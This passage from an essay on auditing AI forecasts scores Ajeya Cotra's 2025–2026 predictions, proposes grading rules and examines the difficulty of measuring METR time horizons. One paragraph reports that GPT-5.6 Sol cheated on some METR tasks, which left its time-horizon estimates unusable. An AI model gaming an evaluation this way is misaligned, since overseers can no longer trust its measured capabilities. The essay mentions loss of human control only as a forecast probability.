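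Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. A forecast of 70% would have gone from too high to too low.

An auditor can settle most such cases with a few rules, published with the questions:

- If the source stops publishing a measure, the question is void unless it names a successor that counts.
- A void question drops out for the forecaster and for every baseline.
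- If a test covers at least 90% of the original tasks, the result stands; below that, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts decides.
- The outcome is whatever was public on the closing date, and the auditor corrects mistakes about it for six months.
- After a correction, the auditor rescores everyone and leaves the old score visible.

Under the third rule, Cybench would stand and RE-Bench would go to a reviewer. The fourth rule would allow the new OSWorld figure if someone had published it by December 31 and the organisers had missed it, but not if it came from a later test.

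The organisers' 2026 survey already has one rule of this kind. Its question about how fast AI's time horizon is doubling switches to METR's updated set of tasks if that set is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies this question.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Cotra registered her answers on December 13, 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She reviewed them in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

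| Topic | Cotra | Survey median | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks other than FrontierMath | Nearly all too high | Three too low, one too high | OSWorld trend too low |
| Revenue (outcome $30.4 billion) | $17 billion | $16 billion | $24.6 billion, trend by company |
| Public concern | Somewhat too high | 2%, too high | 0.45%, no change, slightly too low |
| Risk levels | "Fine", in her own judgment | 60%, 30% and 65% | 50% each |

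Someone who overshot on nearly every benchmark came third because the median was too low on RE-Bench, Cybench and OSWorld, and a moderate overshoot can easily be closer to the outcome than a median that is too low. On Cybench, every forecast from 63% to 100% was closer than the median.

Her revenue forecast has a skill of only 0.07 against the crowd and −1.3 against the trend by company. She still came third because nearly everyone did badly on revenue. She also answered without knowing about o3, which two thirds of the people on the leaderboard had the chance to take into account.

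### Her forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra published median forecasts for five quantities and gave a 20th-to-80th percentile range for four of them. All five forecasts come due at the end of December 31.

| Quantity | Cotra's median and range | Baseline | Known by December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours (15 to 40) | 16, 43 or 54 hours | METR doubts its own measurements |
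| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 169.5 | 174 |
| Annualised December revenue | $110 billion (60 to 300) | $146 billion | Not due |
| Technology named as top issue | 2% (1% to 7%) | 1%, no change | Not due |
| Net favourability of AI | +4 points (−10 to +8) | +4.4, no change | Not due |

*The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported the score of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Cotra's forecast was therefore at least five points too low, and the trend forecast was at least 4.5 points too low. These errors give her a skill of about −0.1 against the trend and 0.75 against a forecast of no change.

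The revenue entry shows why a two-week window for corrections is useful. Cotra described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but from $30.5 billion it is 3.6-fold, and fivefold would be about $153 billion. If she didn't clarify within the two weeks, the auditor should score the $110 billion, because she gave a range around that figure.

Her favourability forecast refers to one pollster's survey and is conditional on someone running a similar survey near the end of the year. If nobody does, the forecast is void.

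#### Ten tasks

She also named five tasks she thought AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 and five harder ones she thought it wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each prediction. In mid-August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed all ten.

| Category | Easier task, about 80% | Status in August | Harder task, about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
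| Logistics | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Four-minute coherent story | Not found, but close | Festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Ten hours as good as a named classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

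If the four harder tasks marked "not done" stay that way, Cotra's Brier score on the ten tasks is between 0.04 and 0.28, depending on the outcomes for the party, the video, the visual novel and the paper. She is right on all ten in the best case and misses four in the worst. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with these probabilities would have four misses or fewer about 97% of the time. The ten tasks therefore can't show that she is badly calibrated, however the doubtful cases turn out.

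In January, Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would "write a paper". By August, AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra at first thought this settled the matter, but several people objected that AI couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. She concluded that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. An auditor has to grade the January wording instead. That stricter reading favours her 20%, but the auditor would have to use it even if it didn't.

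Her August review also changed one of the tasks slightly. In January she compared AI at Slay the Spire 2 with "a top player", and in August with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, which is easier to match. This looks like an honest attempt to be clearer, but the coding sheet should keep the January version.

Cotra delegated much of the August grading to two language models, Fable and Sol, which disagreed about the party. Fable judged that AI had probably managed one without anyone documenting it, and Sol judged that it had not. She leaned towards Sol's answer and called the outcome unclear. A task that people can easily do in private and have no reason to report makes a poor forecasting question, but an auditor could fix that by running the test.

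#### Four extreme milestones

Finally, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. She gave a 5% chance that AI would beat the top human expert in every field by then, a 2.5% chance that it could survive and grow without people, and a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of it.

The first has an unusually exact definition: if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Nobody will run that experiment, so the auditor needs a substitute, such as the judgment of outside evaluators. In June METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In a November summary based on observations from September, METR also considered full automation by the model's successor,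 Mythos 5.2, unlikely, but was uncertain.

If none of the four happens, Cotra's Brier score on them is 0.003, but someone who said 0% to all four without having thought about the subject would get a perfect score of 0. The four are also correlated, because her main route to each of the last three runs through rapid automation of research. They amount to little more than one prediction with a 10% probability, and an auditor would need many such predictions, from many years, to tell whether 10% was right.

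### The March revision

In early March Cotra decided that her forecast of 24 hours was much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that the longest time horizon was about five hours when she made the forecast, but in February METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 tasks in the set that take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

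She also worked out what various trends would have given her in January. The doubling time since 2019 was 212 days, which implies about 16 hours by the end of 2026. The doubling time since 2024 was 118 days, which implies 43 hours, and using 2025 alone gives 54 hours. Her forecast of 24 hours came from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, adjusted slightly upwards. She thinks the most recent year would have been the better guide, which is a useful lesson from a miss. The auditor has to choose the trend first, because whether her January forecast beat the trend can depend on which of the three the auditor uses.

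Measuring the outcome may be the harder problem. METR first published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then cut it to 12 after finding a bug, and even the revised estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Mythos 5 did so well on METR's hardest software tasks that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

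OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so METR calculated its time horizon in three ways, with very different results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists them as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

Here is how each forecast would compare with that one model, counting "over 100" as 100 and "more than 270" as 270. Errors are in doublings, so a forecast of half or twice the true figure is off by one.

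| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Error if 11.3 hours | If 71 hours | If 270 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019: 16 hours | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Cotra, January: 24 hours | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Trend since 2024: 43 hours | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Trend in 2025: 54 hours | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Cotra, March: 100 hours | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Each treatment of cheating produces a different winner. Doublings seem a reasonable scale here. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the figures for 26 AI systems and found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

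If METR publishes a figure it trusts by December 31, the auditor should use it. Otherwise the forecast is void, though the page can still show a table like this one. Cotra's 80th percentile was that the horizon would be too long for METR to bound accurately. A question that allowed "too long to measure" as an answer could have given her credit for foreseeing this difficulty.

Both of her forecasts stay on the record. The January one stood for about seven weeks out of 50, or 14% of the time, and the March one has stood since. With an outcome of 71 hours, her time-weighted error would be about 0.6 doublings.

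Her probability of automated research needs the same treatment. In March she kept it at 10%, after some colleagues had told her it was high. In August she switched to a milestone she calls parity, the point at which the leading company would rather lose all its human technical staff than its AI agents. She expects both milestones at about the same time, but they are separate predictions and should be recorded on separate lines.

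### A sample scorecard

Cotra's page in a published audit might look like this. It includes the 19 main forecasts from January but not the benchmark scores she derived from the index.

| Entry | For 2025 | For 2026, January | For 2026, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 11 | 19 | 1 revised |
| Gradeable | 10 (91%) | 16 to 19 (84% to 100%) | 0 or 1 |
| Skill against no change | Revenue 0.48 | Index 0.75 | Open |
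| Skill against trend | Revenue −1.3 | Index −0.1 | Open |
| Against the crowd | Revenue 0.07; third of 413 overall | Open | Open |
| Brier score on ten tasks | – | 0.04 to 0.28 | – |
| Stance | High on benchmarks, low on revenue | Low on the index and mathematics | Faster than in January |
| Conflicts | – | – | Works at METR |

The three January forecasts that may be impossible to grade are those on the time horizon, the favourability poll and the automation of research. The last row is there because readers should know that by March Cotra worked at METR, which produces one of the measures, though this is no reason to doubt her.

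The auditor can compare her 2026 forecasts with the crowd's once the organisers grade the new survey, which closed on January 25. The survey was still open when she published, so the auditor should check whether respondents copied her.

The scorecard also needs an interval around "third of 413", and the honest interval is enormous. In the Good Judgment Project, people's scores in one season correlated at about 0.7 with their scores in the next, on more than 100 questions. If AI questions separate people equally well, a standard formula for shortening a test puts the correlation for ten questions at

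10r / (1 + 9r) = 0.19, where r = 0.7 / (100 − 99 × 0.7) = 0.023

Someone who comes third should then expect to finish around 130th out of 413 the next time, with a 95% range from about third to about 380th. This calculation is rough, and Cotra may well be better than it suggests, because she has thought about AI timelines for years and explains her reasoning in detail, though her rank by itself adds little to that evidence.

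Her stance is more informative than her rank at this stage. Her errors so far run in both directions, unlike those of a forecaster who always expects fast progress or always expects slow progress.

### Short and long timelines

Respondents also gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who gave 2030 or earlier had a mean score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who gave a later year had a mean of +0.059. The medians were +0.023 and +0.088. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The p-value implies a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.09 to +0.24, while individual scores ranged from −6 to 2. That interval is too narrow, because all the respondents were scored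 on the same five outcomes.

AI Futures Project pointed out that the respondents had a median timeline of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which "naively" suggests that AI is on track for 2030. The half of the respondents with later timelines were also about right on benchmarks, so by the same reasoning AI is equally on track for their dates.

This is possible because people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how much a high score reflects an ability to do real work. Hong's finding that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index still fell short of its standard for an employee fits Erdil's view. The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with it, since companies presumably pay for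 AI because it is useful, and even these bullish respondents expected customers to spend only about half of what they did.

The survey also has very little data on people with very long timelines. Half of the respondents gave a date after 2030, but only a tenth gave one after 2040, so about four in five of the "long" group expected human-level AI in the 2030s. Hardly any respondents would agree with someone who expects it in 2070. The expert panel's median of 2050 would put it in the most sceptical tenth of respondents.

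Individual ranks don't help much either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has some of the shortest timelines of any well-known forecaster, came 41st of 413, and eighth of the 138 who answered before o3. His colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came tenth and 16th. These good results count against the idea that people with short timelines don't understand how AI is progressing, but they come only from staff at one organisation who agreed to share their names. All three overestimated progress on at least one benchmark, so they didn't do well just by guessing high.

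A reader choosing between a forecaster who says 2029 and one who says 2045 should therefore give little weight to near-term benchmark accuracy, unless one of them did very badly. It makes more sense to ask each forecaster what would be different in the next year or two if they are right. For example, the 2026 survey includes a question on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who build it. Lifland and Erdil could disagree widely about uplift even if they gave nearly the same forecast for next December's benchmark scores.
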